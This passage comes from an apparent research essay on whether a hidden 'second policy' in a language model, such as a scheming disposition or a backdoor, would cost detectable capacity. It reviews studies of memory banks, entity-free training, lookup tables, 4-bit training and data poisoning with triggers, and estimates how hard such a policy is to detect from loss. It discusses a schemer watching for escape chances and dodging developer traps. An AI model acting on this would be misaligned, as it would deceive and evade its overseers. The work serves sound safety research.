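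Paudel and Sheshappanavar trained models whose main layers used only three possible weight values throughout. At 25 million parameters, these models first stored 0.35 to 0.40 bits per parameter, then lost more than half of that by the end of training. Their final capacity was 9% of the 16-bit model's, although their loss was only 0.46 nats higher. ("Whether anyone would notice the cost" discusses training at low precision.)

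The collapse in measured capacity came from a single detail, the month of each person's birth, which the models never learned to predict. Late in training, the output weights for the months grew out of control, and the predictions became very confident and wrong. Measured capacity depends on the sum of the losses on all the details, so the huge errors on the month cancelled out what the models knew about everything else, even though their other predictions hardly changed. When Paudel and Sheshappanavar removed the month from the biographies, or made it predictable from the first name, the collapse did not happen. They leave open how much knowledge the models had really lost, and a separate estimate based on compression showed no drop. The collapse is therefore poor evidence that models short of capacity discard facts.

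### Fetching facts from a memory bank

The opposite intervention is to give a model separate storage for facts. If facts and skills compete for capacity, this should make the model better at other tasks.

Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, built such a system at Apple. They grouped 3.2 billion web documents by topic, then repeatedly divided each group into 16 smaller ones to make a tree. Each group in the upper three levels has its own block of parameters. For each text, the system fetches the blocks for the closest matching topics and attaches them to an ordinary language model, called the anchor. With an anchor of 160 million parameters, it adds about 18 million parameters at a time from a bank of 4.6 billion.

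For comparison, they trained a generic block of the same size that doesn't depend on the topic. The next table gives average scores in per cent and the loss on Wikipedia, converted from perplexity. The common-knowledge tests mostly involve reading a passage or working out what a pronoun refers to. The specific-knowledge tests include trivia and school science.

| Anchor | Memory | Common knowledge | Specific knowledge | Wikipedia loss (nats) |
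|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | generic | 47.9 | 35.7 | 2.82 |
| 160M | fetched | 48.7 | 40.3 | 2.65 |
| 410M | none | 53.2 | 41.1 | 2.62 |
| 410M | generic | 55.5 | 41.8 | 2.62 |
| 410M | fetched | 56.1 | 45.9 | 2.52 |

Fetching the right memories improved specific knowledge by more than 4 points at both sizes and common knowledge by less than 1 point. The benefit was greatest for rare facts. A 1.4-billion-parameter model gave the correct atomic numbers for the chemical elements that appear least often in the training text 17% of the time without memories and 83% with them.

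Comparing the 410M model with no memory to the one with the generic block tests for competition for capacity. Both saw 2.2 trillion tokens. The model with the generic block scored 2.3 points higher on common knowledge, even without access to the bank during the test. Pouransari and colleagues suggest that the anchor had moved its long-tail knowledge into the bank and used the freed space for other things.

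There are simpler explanations. The generic block adds about 50 million parameters, or 12%. Going from 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters raises the common-knowledge score by 8.9 points, and at that rate 12% more parameters would add about 0.8 points. The two models also followed different training schedules, because the one with memories started from a finished 410M model. And if the anchor had lost its rare facts, it should have recalled them less well without the bank, but its specific-knowledge score was slightly higher and its Wikipedia loss was the same.

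This intervention happens during training, unlike pruning, so the network can adapt to it. But the bank adds billions of parameters, whereas a second policy would have to share the existing ones.

### Training on text without names

Another way to keep facts out of a model's weights is to remove them from its training text. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, replaced the names of people, places, companies and other entities with placeholders. A model trained on the altered text could learn that some person was born in some city, but not who or where. They trained pairs of models, one on the original text and one on the altered text, at sizes from 135 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained each model further on the tasks it would be tested on.

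Factual recall almost disappeared. After 20 billion tokens of training, a 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 3.7% on a test of facts from memory, while its ordinary counterpart scored 33.8%. But the model scored higher than its counterpart on reading comprehension, where the relevant passage was supplied (56.7% against 49.8%), and on two tests of everyday reasoning (48.3% against 43.1% and 71.6% against 66.7%).

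Its training objective was harder, though. In the runs with 10 billion tokens, the loss on held-out text was 2.26 nats for the knowledgeless model and 0.95 for the ordinary one. Each figure comes from the model's own version of the text, so the difference doesn't measure what the model lost. Placeholders are harder to predict than names, however good the model is. (The ordinary model's loss is also surprisingly low for its size and amount of training.)

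It is tempting to conclude that the model used the space freed from facts to reason better. Three features of the results suggest otherwise:

- The improvement did not shrink as the models grew. If a lack of space had been holding back the ordinary models, the smallest should have benefited most, but on reading comprehension it gained least.
- The models had seen too little text for capacity to be their main limitation. For 1.7 billion parameters and 2.5 billion tokens, the smallest amount of text used, Hoffmann and colleagues' formula attributes about three times as much loss to limited data as to limited capacity.
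- Most of the improvement did not require forgetting. Cohen and colleagues took an ordinary model and continued its training on text without names. Its average score on everyday reasoning rose from 55.6% to 58.9%, about two thirds of the way to the 60.8% of a model that had never seen names. Its recall fell only from 34.1% to 28.5%, compared with 2.9% for the model that had never seen names.

Cohen and colleagues themselves attribute the better scores to these models learning to rely on the text they are given. A model has no remembered facts about a placeholder, so it has to use the passage. This would improve the scores even if facts and reasoning did not compete for capacity.

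### A lookup table for common phrases

The clearest evidence of competition comes from Engram, a lookup memory developed at DeepSeek. It uses the last two or three tokens to find vectors in a large table and adds them to the network's internal state. A gate reduces the vectors' influence when they don't fit the context.

In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) compared two mixture-of-experts models, each with 26.7 billion parameters, 3.8 billion of them used per token. Both trained on the same 262 billion tokens in the same order. For the Engram version, they removed 17 of the 72 selectable sub-networks in each layer and put the freed parameters into a 5.7-billion-parameter lookup table, so unlike Apple's system, it gains no extra capacity.

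| Measure | Without Engram | With Engram |
|---|---|---|
| Validation loss (nats) | 1.634 | 1.622 |
| TriviaQA | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| PopQA (facts about less well-known entities) | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mostly reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 70.1 | 73.8 |
| GSM8K | 58.4 | 60.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37.8 | 40.8 |

Adding a memory for phrases improved reasoning more than recall of trivia, perhaps unexpectedly. Cheng and colleagues examined the models' internal states to find out why. An ordinary model needs several layers to work out that "Diana, Princess of Wales" refers to one particular person, but a lookup table can provide this almost at once. The Engram model's internal state at layer 5 most resembled the ordinary model's state at about layer 12, so its later layers could start on harder work sooner.

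Knowledge and reasoning seem to compete here for processing steps as well as storage. If a second policy used several layers to detect whether the model was being watched, it could leave fewer steps for reasoning, even if it took up very few parameters.

A model needs room for both lookup and calculation, and too much of either makes it worse. In a series of smaller models with a fixed total size, Cheng and colleagues varied how much of the spare capacity went into the lookup table. The loss was lowest when the table had 20% to 25% of that capacity, at 1.711 nats compared with 1.725 for a model with no table. With about 60% in the table, the advantage had disappeared.

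When Cheng and colleagues switched off the table in the finished model, the model kept only 29% of its TriviaQA score but 81% to 93% of its scores on reading comprehension. This resembles the result of Merullo and colleagues' edit and has the same weakness, because the network had learned to rely on the table and had no chance to replace it. Cheng and colleagues discuss only facts and reading because they expect the sudden removal to distort the results on more complex tasks.

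The equal-sized models are a better guide to displacement, since both could arrange their capacity during training. However, there was only one of each at this size, so some of the differences in the table may be due to chance. Engram also adds a type of storage that ordinary networks lack, so the losses from a second policy would not simply be Engram's gains in reverse.

The ordinary model and the Engram model differed by only 0.012 nats in loss but by 5 points on BIG-Bench Hard. Cheng and colleagues also compared the ordinary model with an earlier version of the Engram model that had the same pretraining loss. After identical further training on long documents, the earlier Engram version found 97.0% of the items hidden in a long text, and the ordinary model found 84.2%. A second policy could therefore noticeably reduce a model's skill while raising its loss only slightly, if it took capacity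 that the skill depends on.

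## What a second policy would displace

If training keeps the most useful features, we can estimate how much performance a model would lose by making room for a second policy. This depends almost entirely on which features the policy displaces.

### The cost of giving up one per cent

Imagine that a model's capacity consists of a million equal units. Each unit holds one feature, and the feature ranked i has a utility of i^−1.34. The model has learned the million most useful features and none of the rest. As in the theory of Michaud and colleagues, its remaining reducible loss is the sum of the utilities of the features it lacks:

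R = Σ_{i>n} i^−1.34 ≈ n^−0.34 / 0.34

With n = 1,000,000, R is about 0.0268. The scale is arbitrary, so only comparisons matter. R covers only the loss due to limited capacity, not the loss due to limited data.

Now let a second policy take 10,000 units, or 1%. If the model gives up its least useful features, it keeps the first 990,000, and R rises by

0.99^−0.34 − 1 ≈ 0.34%

If the model instead gives up a random 1% of the features it has learned, it loses on average 1% of their total utility. The utilities of the first million features add up to about 3.52, so the expected increase in loss is 0.0352. That is 131% of R, so the remaining loss more than doubles. The increase is about 380 times as large as with the efficient choice.

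Both the exponent and the 1% are illustrative. Nobody has measured how much of a model a disposition to scheme would occupy. Both costs shrink roughly in proportion to the policy's size, so a policy that took 0.01% of the units would cost 0.0034% or 1.3%. The exponent matters more. The value 1.34 comes from Hoffmann and colleagues' fit, and other measurements give lower values:

| Exponent | Source of the estimate | Least useful 1% | Random 1% | Ratio |
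|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.083 | Pythia models (Michaud and colleagues) | 0.08% | 2.3% | 28 |
| 1.283 | educational web text (Gu and colleagues) | 0.28% | 57% | 200 |
| 1.34 | Hoffmann and colleagues' fit | 0.34% | 131% | 380 |

The results of the random choice also vary widely around their average. The ten most useful features hold 63% of the total utility, and a random 1% would include none of them about nine times in ten. In those cases the average penalty is 48%, still 140 times the penalty for the efficient choice.

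Even a little inefficiency would degrade the model much more. If 9,900 of the 10,000 units come from the bottom of the ranking and the other 100 come from anywhere, the expected degradation rises from 0.34% to about 1.65%, with nearly all of the increase coming from those 100 units. The claim that a second policy would displace only obscure knowledge therefore depends on training reallocating capacity very efficiently.

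For that to happen, the model must be able to store the policy without disturbing other features, training must be able to reallocate capacity, and the policy must not need computation on every input.

### If features share space

The calculation gives each feature its own unit, but features overlap in a network with superposition. In the toy model of *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, the typical squared overlap between two features under strong superposition is about 1/m, where m is the network's width. Losing 1% of the width therefore increases the interference by about 1%, for common features as well as rare ones.

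The total increase in loss might not change much. Across four families of open models, the part of the loss that depends on size fell as width to the power −0.91, and in the Chinchilla family the number of parameters grew as width to the power 2.52. Together these imply that a model with 1% fewer parameters would have about 0.36% more of this loss, almost the same as the 0.34% above. But the damage would be spread over many subjects. Rare features would still be damaged more, since the most frequent features in the toy model have the strongest representations and overlap less.

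However, a second policy adds features to a network without making it narrower, which is a gentler change. If a network represents ν features as vectors of equal length in m dimensions, the largest squared overlap between any two of them must be at least

κ² = (ν − m) / (m(ν − 1))

With 50,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, adding another 500 raises κ² by less than 0.1%. Features also interfere only when they are active, and the loss in the toy model was roughly proportional to the average number active at once. A policy whose features stayed inactive on nearly all text should therefore add little to the loss, even in a crowded network.

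This reasoning extrapolates far from a toy model. A survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), notes that the evidence from real models concerns the output layer, where each token counts as one feature. That evidence doesn't show that overlap explains how loss changes with model size throughout the network.

### If the policy arrives late

A second policy that first appears during fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, rather than pretraining, develops in a network that is already full. The training data in these later stages contain few of the rare facts learned in pretraining, so if an update damages one, there may be no later example to repair it.

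Teaching a finished model new facts can make it forget what it knew. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), a model fine-tuned on new individuals lost much of its recall of the earlier individuals within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in text about the earlier individuals reduced the loss. Competition for storage can't be the main explanation in this case, because the model had stored little new knowledge when the loss occurred.

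The lost facts need not be obscure either. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) measures forgetting on facts that the model recalled reliably before training on unfamiliar ones, and finds that it loses some of these too. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) tests whether popularity protects a fact. Before fine-tuning, a model correctly matched 43 terms from a gene database to their identification numbers. It got 24 of them wrong at some point during fine-tuning. Neither the frequency of the terms nor that of their identifiers predicted which ones it would lose, but it was less likely to lose terms that were included in the fine-tuning data. The sample is small, so the test could have missed a moderate effect of popularity, but the result looks more like random displacement than efficient displacement.

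Forgotten facts may still be in the weights. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) describes a language model that recalled about 87% of a set of old facts before learning new ones. By the time it knew 34% of the new facts, it recalled only 73% of the old ones. A version edited to remove a single direction had the same score on the new facts but recalled 88% of the old ones. Removing a random direction had no such effect. At least some of the forgetting was therefore interference with retrieval, which further training might undo.

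Learning new facts differs from acquiring a second policy, so these experiments don't establish how much a second policy would disturb what a model has already learned. They do show that the efficient calculation is unreliable just after a model learns something new. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into later training would bring the result closer to that calculation.

### If the policy runs on every input

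A feature that is idle most of the time can use few resources, but a schemer may need to do some of its reasoning repeatedly. Carlsmith suggests that a model could store its decision to perform well in training and reuse it, which would replace computation with storage. But the model might have to keep checking for a chance to escape, because the situation changes.

If the check ran on every input, it would worsen common predictions as well as rare ones. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, limited capacity accounts for about 0.08 nats of Chinchilla's loss, so giving up the least useful 1% of the model's capacity would add about 0.0003 nats. A check that lowered the probability of every correct token by one part in a thousand would add 0.001 nats, more than three times as much. The Engram experiments suggest that the check could also impair reasoning, since freeing the early layers from routine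 work seemed to leave more of the network for harder tasks.

A model could avoid most of this computation by looking for a simple cue and running the full check only when it found one. But Carlsmith doubts that a cautious schemer could rely on simple cues if its developers were setting traps for it. If it waited for an unmistakable opportunity, it might meanwhile help humans make AI safer, but if it spent too much effort looking for opportunities, it would do worse at its task and training would penalise it.

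A second policy would displace less if it could reuse what the model has already learned. A capable language model has to learn about deception, surveillance and people's motives to predict ordinary text. It may also have learned how AI training works, because people write about it. The second policy would then need to add only the parts that connect this knowledge to the model's own behaviour. Those parts would displace something else, but nearly all the other machinery the policy relies on already lowers the loss. Reuse does little to reduce the computation needed to run a check, though, because a reused concept still takes processing steps each time.

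### Whether the least useful features are obscure facts

Even a perfectly efficient reallocation could remove more than trivia. Rare skills, such as modular addition in Huang and colleagues' experiments, can rank as low as rare facts, and Merullo and colleagues' edit badly impaired arithmetic.

There is good evidence that obscure facts rank at least near the bottom. Gu and colleagues used 14,000 questions about facts from Wikidata and estimated each fact's popularity from Wikipedia page views. For each model, they found the lowest popularity above which it answered 60% of questions correctly. This threshold generally fell as models grew in the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families. The facts a slightly smaller model would miss are therefore less popular than those it would keep, but this doesn't show how they rank against skills.

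Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, compared knowledge with programming, which they used as a stand-in for reasoning. They trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine levels of compute. With compute fixed, a larger model has to train on less text, so some intermediate size gives the lowest loss. They found this size separately for knowledge questions and for code, using the loss on the correct answers. The best size for knowledge questions was larger than the best size for overall validation loss, while the best size for code was smaller, which left compute for more text.

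The training mix contained about three times as much knowledge-rich text as code, which could have caused the difference in optimal model size. At the lowest level of compute, Roberts and colleagues varied the proportions and found that the optimal model size for each skill increased with that skill's share of the text. At equal shares, the optimal size was still larger for knowledge than for code. They suggest that facts are harder to compress than code.

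This supports the view that extra capacity goes disproportionately to facts. But the experiment compares the value of parameters and data for each skill, and coding can benefit more from data than from parameters yet still get worse when a model loses capacity. Writing code is also only a rough stand-in for reasoning, since much code consists of familiar patterns.

### The case that the last improvements are the deepest

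The opposing view is that reasoning is what remains to be learned after a model has learned everything easy. Its best-known statement is Gwern's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written after OpenAI announced GPT-3 in 2020. Gwern describes a model that first learns how often each letter occurs, then spelling, then which words go together, then grammar. Each stage is more sophisticated than the one before but lowers the average error by less.

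If a model guesses at random whether Janelle ate some ice cream because "she" or "he" likes sweet things, this adds one bit to its loss. Averaged over the sentence's 73 characters, that is only 0.014 bits per character, yet any human reader would notice a wrong pronoun. Gwern argues that errors such as treating a character as alive ten sentences after their death add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character. He estimates human performance at around 0.7 bits per character and the models' shortfall at more than 0.4. To close that gap, a model would have to get causality, common sense and people's intentions right in the few places where the next word depends on them.

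The essay compares this with human decisions. Almost everyone manages everyday actions such as picking up a cup, and people differ mainly in how they handle rare and unfamiliar choices. One bad decision out of millions can put someone in prison, so a tiny improvement in the average may matter a lot if it comes from getting such a decision right.

Hard problems also magnify small differences in loss. The AI newsletter Interconnects points out that the last few tokens a model gets wrong can decide whether it solves one. Suppose a solution requires 1,000 correct tokens in a row. If the model has a 0.999 probability of getting each one right, it completes the solution 37% of the time. At 0.998, it succeeds 14% of the time, although the loss rises by only 0.001 nats per token.

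If this view is right, adding a second policy to a capacity-bound model could displace some of its best reasoning. The model's loss would barely increase, as it would if the model had forgotten some trivia instead. A small increase in loss is therefore no evidence that the model has forgotten only facts.

The pronoun example shows that an important ability can have a small effect on the loss. It doesn't show that most of the remaining loss comes from such abilities, because knowing a brass band's founding year has a small effect too. Gwern acknowledges that a model might keep absorbing facts without ever reaching higher forms of thought, but argues that GPT-3's success made this less plausible. GPT-3's new abilities show that scaling improved reasoning as well as knowledge, but they don't show how much of the reduction in loss came from each.

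Another of Gwern's arguments helps to explain why general reasoning might survive. A network could probably store tens of thousands of separate sums in the space needed for a general method of addition, so a table takes less space when there are only a few sums. Once the training text contains enough different sums, the method lowers the loss more for the space it takes up. A widely used method should therefore outlast many isolated facts. By the same argument, specialised methods are less secure, because if a method applies to few examples, a model with less capacity might fall back on a table of the most common cases and fail on the others.

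A second policy could displace only what a model has already learned. A sceptical LessWrong post, *larger language models may disappoint you*, describes a scenario in which most of the abilities we associate with general intelligence lie in the last sliver of loss above the irreducible level. The sliver could be so small that researchers would need far larger test sets to detect it. In that case, today's models wouldn't have these abilities, and a second policy could displace only the least useful things they had learned.

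If training reallocated capacity well, a second policy would probably displace mostly obscure knowledge, along with some rare or intricate skills. Roberts and colleagues' results suggest that more facts than skills would be displaced, as does Li's finding that newer models of a given size reason better but recall hardly any more obscure facts. Three other results suggest that some skills would be displaced too: the damage to arithmetic, the rare skills that small models failed to learn, and the Engram model's gain in reasoning at almost the same loss.

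### Tests with and without an added behaviour

A direct test of what a second policy displaces would be to train two models, identical except for a conditional behaviour added to one, and compare their losses on common and rare tokens and facts. A backdoor counts as a second policy because it is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. No such comparison has turned up in the research on backdoors, although the field is large and one may exist.

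Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) come closest in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on text that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained a trigger followed by random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising the perplexity of the model's output after the trigger by more than 200. A rise of 50 already means noticeably broken text. For the largest model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens.

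Souly and colleagues compared each model's output with and without the trigger. This comparison shows that the behaviour depended on the trigger, but it can't show what the model would have known without the backdoor.

They also resumed training a half-trained 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The model continued to write in English when the trigger was absent or when the prompt contained a similar but incorrect trigger. Further training on clean text, for at least 1,700 steps, gradually weakened the backdoor.

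Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. On standard language benchmarks, this poisoned model scored about the same as a model fine-tuned without the poisoned examples. The benchmarks measure general ability, and Souly and colleagues don't break the results down by how common a token or fact is.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports a similar result with small models fine-tuned to answer simple factual questions, such as what the capital of Peru is. The models were trained to answer correctly even if the user suggested a wrong answer, but to agree with the user after a trigger phrase. Accuracy without the trigger stayed at about 88%. A model that drops its least useful facts should still keep national capitals, so this result is compatible with the loss of many obscure facts.

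These backdoors are also too simple to be a good test. Recognizing a trigger and switching to German might need very few parameters. If a backdoor took up a millionth of a model's capacity, efficient displacement would raise the remaining reducible loss by about 0.00003%, which is too little for any benchmark to detect. We would therefore expect unchanged scores whether the model had lost trivia, reasoning or nothing at all.

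Gu and colleagues added something much larger to a model, though it was knowledge rather than a conditional behaviour. They trained 410-million-parameter models on 32 billion tokens, with invented biographies making up 30% of the tokens in one run. That model's loss on web text was 0.05 nats higher than that of a model trained without them, and its average benchmark accuracy was 2.1 points lower. But it had memorised almost none of the biographies, so storing them can't explain the worse results. It was also trained on 30% less web text, which alone would raise the loss by about 0.05 nats according to Hoffmann and colleagues' formula.

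The run in which Gu and colleagues removed 44% of the biographies is more informative, because the model learned about 510,000 of the rest. At 48 bits each, these contain about 24 million bits, or 3% of what the model could hold at 2 bits per parameter. Its average benchmark score stayed within 2 points of the clean model's. At least during pretraining, a model can therefore learn a substantial amount of extra material without an obvious loss of general ability. The benchmarks don't show which facts or skills, if any, this material displaced.

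A better test would use a conditional behaviour that needs a known and substantial amount of storage, such as a large table of answers that the model gives only after a password. The clean model would train on the same ordinary text, with random filler in place of the table to keep the amount of useful training the same. Researchers could then compare the two models on facts grouped by frequency and on rare skills such as modular addition. Repeating the experiment with the table added after pretraining would show how much the result depends on giving the network time to rearrange itself.

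## Whether anyone would notice the cost

In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) trained the same small networks with 16-bit and with 4-bit numbers, then tested them on facts of known frequency. The 4-bit models learned rare facts more slowly, but their average loss barely reflected this. The handicap in this experiment was low-precision arithmetic instead of a second policy.

### Rare facts under 4-bit training

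Training a network is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers, which is faster when each number has fewer bits. Developers usually judge a low-precision method by its validation loss, the loss on text kept out of training. Lu and Zhang asked whether two models with the same validation loss also know the same things.

They used invented biographies, like those in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, to control the number of exposures. They divided the people into nine equal groups, whose biographies appeared 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256 times. They trained some models only on biographies and others on a billion tokens of educational web text in which biographies of 20,000 people made up 7.2%.

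Recall rises with the number of exposures, and low precision moves this curve to the right. Lu and Zhang summarise the shift as an exposure multiplier. If a 16-bit model needs 20 exposures to recall half of the facts and a 4-bit model needs 30, the multiplier at that level of recall is 1.5. More formally, let x₁₆(ℓ) and x₄(ℓ) be the base-2 logarithms of the exposures each model needs to reach recall ℓ. Then

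m = 2^(average of [x₄(ℓ) − x₁₆(ℓ)])

with the average over recall levels from 20% to 80%. These are the results for their 40-million-parameter design, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets where the uncertainty matters most:

| Measure | Biographies only | Mixed with web text |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in validation loss | 0.5% | 2% |
| Multiplier after the same number of tokens | 1.32 (1.16–1.50) | 1.52 (1.35–1.71) |
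| The same, with both models answering in 16-bit | 1.26 | 1.30 |
| Multiplier at equal loss | 1.25 (1.13–1.38) | 1.22 (1.10–1.36) |
| The same, with both models answering in 16-bit | 1.21 | 1.11 (0.97–1.26) |

A 4-bit model also rounds numbers while it answers, which can hide facts it has stored. Having both models answer in 16-bit arithmetic removes this effect, and most of the deficit remains when the models are trained on the same amount of text. The evidence is weaker when the models are compared at equal loss, for which Lu and Zhang used the 16-bit model from slightly earlier in its training, when its loss matched the 4-bit model's final loss. On web text, the interval for the 16-bit answers includes 1, which would mean no deficit.

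The harm that was hardest to notice came from rounding only the backward pass, which calculates gradients. This raised the loss by just 0.1% on average, but the model needed 1.13 times as many exposures.

Choosing a training method by its loss can also leave much of the factual deficit in place. Lu and Zhang adapted a published recipe from NVIDIA for improving 4-bit training. On biographies alone, it closed 60% of the gap in loss but only 42% of the gap in exposures, measured on a logarithmic scale. On web text, it cut the excess loss from 1.96% to 1.15%, but the multiplier fell only from 1.48 to 1.41.

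### Why the average hides the delay

The way loss weights facts explains most of this. Let L(x) be the 16-bit model's loss on a fact that it has seen 2^x times. If 4-bit training delays learning by δ doublings, the 4-bit model's loss on the same fact is L(x − δ). A multiplier of 1.32 corresponds to a δ of 0.40. Let q(x) be the proportion of facts that appear 2^x times. The test biographies repeat each person as often, relative to the others, as the training text does, so the average increase in loss on the words that state facts is

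ΔL = Σ q(x) 2^x [L(x − δ) − L(x)] / Σ q(x) 2^x

For a small delay, the term in square brackets is about δ times the steepness of the learning curve at x. Both models have already learned very common facts, so the curve there is flat and the delay makes almost no difference. The curve is steep for rare facts that the model is still learning, but the factor 2^x gives them very little weight.

With nine equal groups, the weights 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256 add up to 511, so the people who appear 256 times account for half of the weight. Those who appear one, two or four times make up a third of the people but only 1.4% of the weight.

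On biographies alone, 4-bit training raised the loss by 0.67 to 0.85 nats on facts seen one to four times and by at most 0.07 nats on facts seen 32 times or more. The average increase was 0.32 nats when every fact counted once, but only 0.04 nats when each fact was weighted by how often it appeared. The other words in the biographies are the same for everyone, and including them diluted the average increase further.

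The validation text for the mixed models was ordinary web text that mentioned none of the invented people. The missing facts could not have raised the loss on this text, so the 2% increase must have come from worse predictions of other things. Similarly, developers can't tell from validation loss that their model has failed to learn obscure facts if the validation text doesn't mention those facts.

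These experiments concern slow learning rather than a lack of storage. Lu and Zhang added random noise to the gradients of a 16-bit model, matching the size and pattern of the rounding errors in the backward pass, and reproduced the harm from rounding that pass. Adam, the standard method for adjusting a network's weights, divides each adjustment by an estimate of the gradient's typical size. Noise raises this estimate, which makes the adjustments smaller. In a simplified model where the noise has r times the variance of the gradient everywhere, a fact needs √(1 + r) times as many exposures. Noise also makes the adjustments less accurate, and in a test at twice the normal rounding error, this inaccuracy accounted for about two thirds of the harm.

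Lu and Zhang's largest model had 97 million parameters. They trained none of their models on more than a billion tokens, and they simulated the 4-bit arithmetic instead of using 4-bit hardware. It is unknown whether the multiplier grows or shrinks in production models. But the weighting argument depends only on how often each fact appears in the text, so it applies equally to facts that a second policy has displaced.

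### Comparing a model with its twin

Suppose a careful developer could detect an increase in loss of 0.001 nats per token. In the earlier calculations for Chinchilla, a check that made every correct token slightly less likely raised the loss by that much. A policy that displaced only the model's least useful features would have to take up about 3.5% of the model's capacity to raise the loss by the same amount.

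Suppose a developer has a twin, a model that is identical except that it lacks the second policy. Both models read the same text, and the developer subtracts one loss from the other at each token. Assume that these differences have a standard deviation of 0.3 nats, a figure chosen for illustration. After n tokens, the standard error of their average is 0.3/√n. For the gap to equal three standard errors,

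0.001 = 3 × 0.3/√n

so √n is 900 and n is 810,000 tokens, about as much text as several novels. Errors within a document are related, which could raise the number considerably, and a developer who wanted to be nearly certain of reaching the three-error threshold would need about 2.25 million tokens even without that complication. Either amount is trivial for a company that trains on trillions of tokens.

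The twin is hard to get because two models trained from scratch differ even if neither has a second policy. Their starting weights are random, and so is the order of the text they are trained on. In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026), the final losses of five 50-million-parameter models that differed only in their random seeds had a standard deviation of 0.0027 nats. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports 0.008 nats for 300-million-parameter models trained on only 200 million tokens. Changing just the starting weights or just the order of the text produced almost as much variation as changing both.

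Fixing the seed does not remove all variation in loss between runs. *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026) repeated several runs with the same nominal seed and settings, and the losses still differed by up to 0.0029.

Differences between seeds can be larger during training. In *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026), the training-loss curves of 124-million-parameter models with different seeds differed by roughly 0.011 to 0.016 nats on average. These curves are noisier than a final validation loss, so the figures do not directly estimate how much two finished models would differ.

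More test text does not reduce this variation between training runs. If the loss has a standard deviation of 0.0027 nats across runs, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 0.0038 nats, almost four times the gap we are looking for. Averaging over many runs would help, but detecting the gap at three standard errors would take about 130 runs with the policy and 130 without it. Larger models may vary less, but nobody would train a frontier model even ten times for this.

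Branching both models from the same checkpoint would avoid differences that arise earlier in training. This would suit an experiment in which researchers deliberately plant a policy. But if a policy developed unintentionally, the developer would not know what to leave out of the twin's training. The twin might then develop the same policy, and comparing the two models would show nothing.

### Comparing a model with its forecast

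Without a twin, a developer can compare the model's loss with a forecast based on smaller models. The best forecasts are very accurate. Marin Community's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, a page about one model in the open Delphi family, reports a forecast registered before the largest Delphi model, with 25 billion parameters, was trained. The forecast used about 300 times less compute than the training run and came within 0.2% of the final loss, which would be 0.004 nats for a loss of 2 nats.

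*Meta Models* (2026) reports that the team's forecasts for the seven larger Delphi runs were off by 0.018 nats on average. Its own method, which learns from the settings of earlier runs to correct a standard scaling formula, reduced the average error to 0.009 nats. On the largest run, that method's forecast was still off by 0.032 nats, or 32 times the gap of interest.

*InfoLaw* (2026) reports that its formula predicted loss with an average error of 0.15% and a maximum error of 0.96% for models of up to 7 billion parameters and mixtures of text that were not used to fit it. At a loss of 2 nats, these errors would be 0.003 and 0.019 nats.

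Part of the difficulty, as *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains, is that a small error in the fitted curve grows the further the curve is extended. If a forecaster extends a curve to 300 times more compute and has the exponent wrong by 0.01, the forecast of the reducible loss is off by a factor of 300^0.01, or about 6%. For a reducible loss of 0.2 nats, this alone is an error of about 0.012 nats.

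Not knowing the irreducible loss adds to the forecast error. In *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026), a curve that left it out predicted a loss 0.50 nats too low for the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model. Including it greatly improved the forecasts, but forecasters have to estimate it from the same few runs as the curve's other parameters.

Even a perfect forecast could miss a second policy if the smaller models had one too. Suppose the policy takes up a fraction c of the capacity at every size. The capacity term in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula becomes

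A / [(1 − c)N]^α = [A(1 − c)^−α] / N^α

which has the same shape as before with a slightly larger constant. The fit would absorb the cost into that constant, and the largest model would land exactly on its forecast. A forecast could reveal a policy only if the policy appeared, or began to take a larger share of capacity, somewhere between the small models and the large one. Its cost would then also have to exceed the forecasting error.

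Ordinary benchmarks would not detect the displacement any more reliably. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens with eight different seeds. Their accuracy on many benchmarks varied greatly, even when the text order was the same and only the starting weights differed. Perplexity on Wikipedia was more stable, but Allen-Zhu considers it an unreliable measure of capability.

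### Testing the right facts

A test of obscure facts could be much more sensitive than the average loss. If the entire 0.001-nat increase falls on 0.1% of tokens, the loss on each of those tokens rises by 1 nat, and the model's probability for the right answer falls to about 37% of what it was.

Losses on obscure facts vary more than losses on ordinary words, so this estimate uses a standard deviation of 3 nats for these tokens, ten times the earlier assumption. A comparison with a twin would reach three standard errors after (3 × 3/1)², or 81 tokens, instead of 810,000. Differences between seeds also matter less, provided they don't systematically affect these facts.

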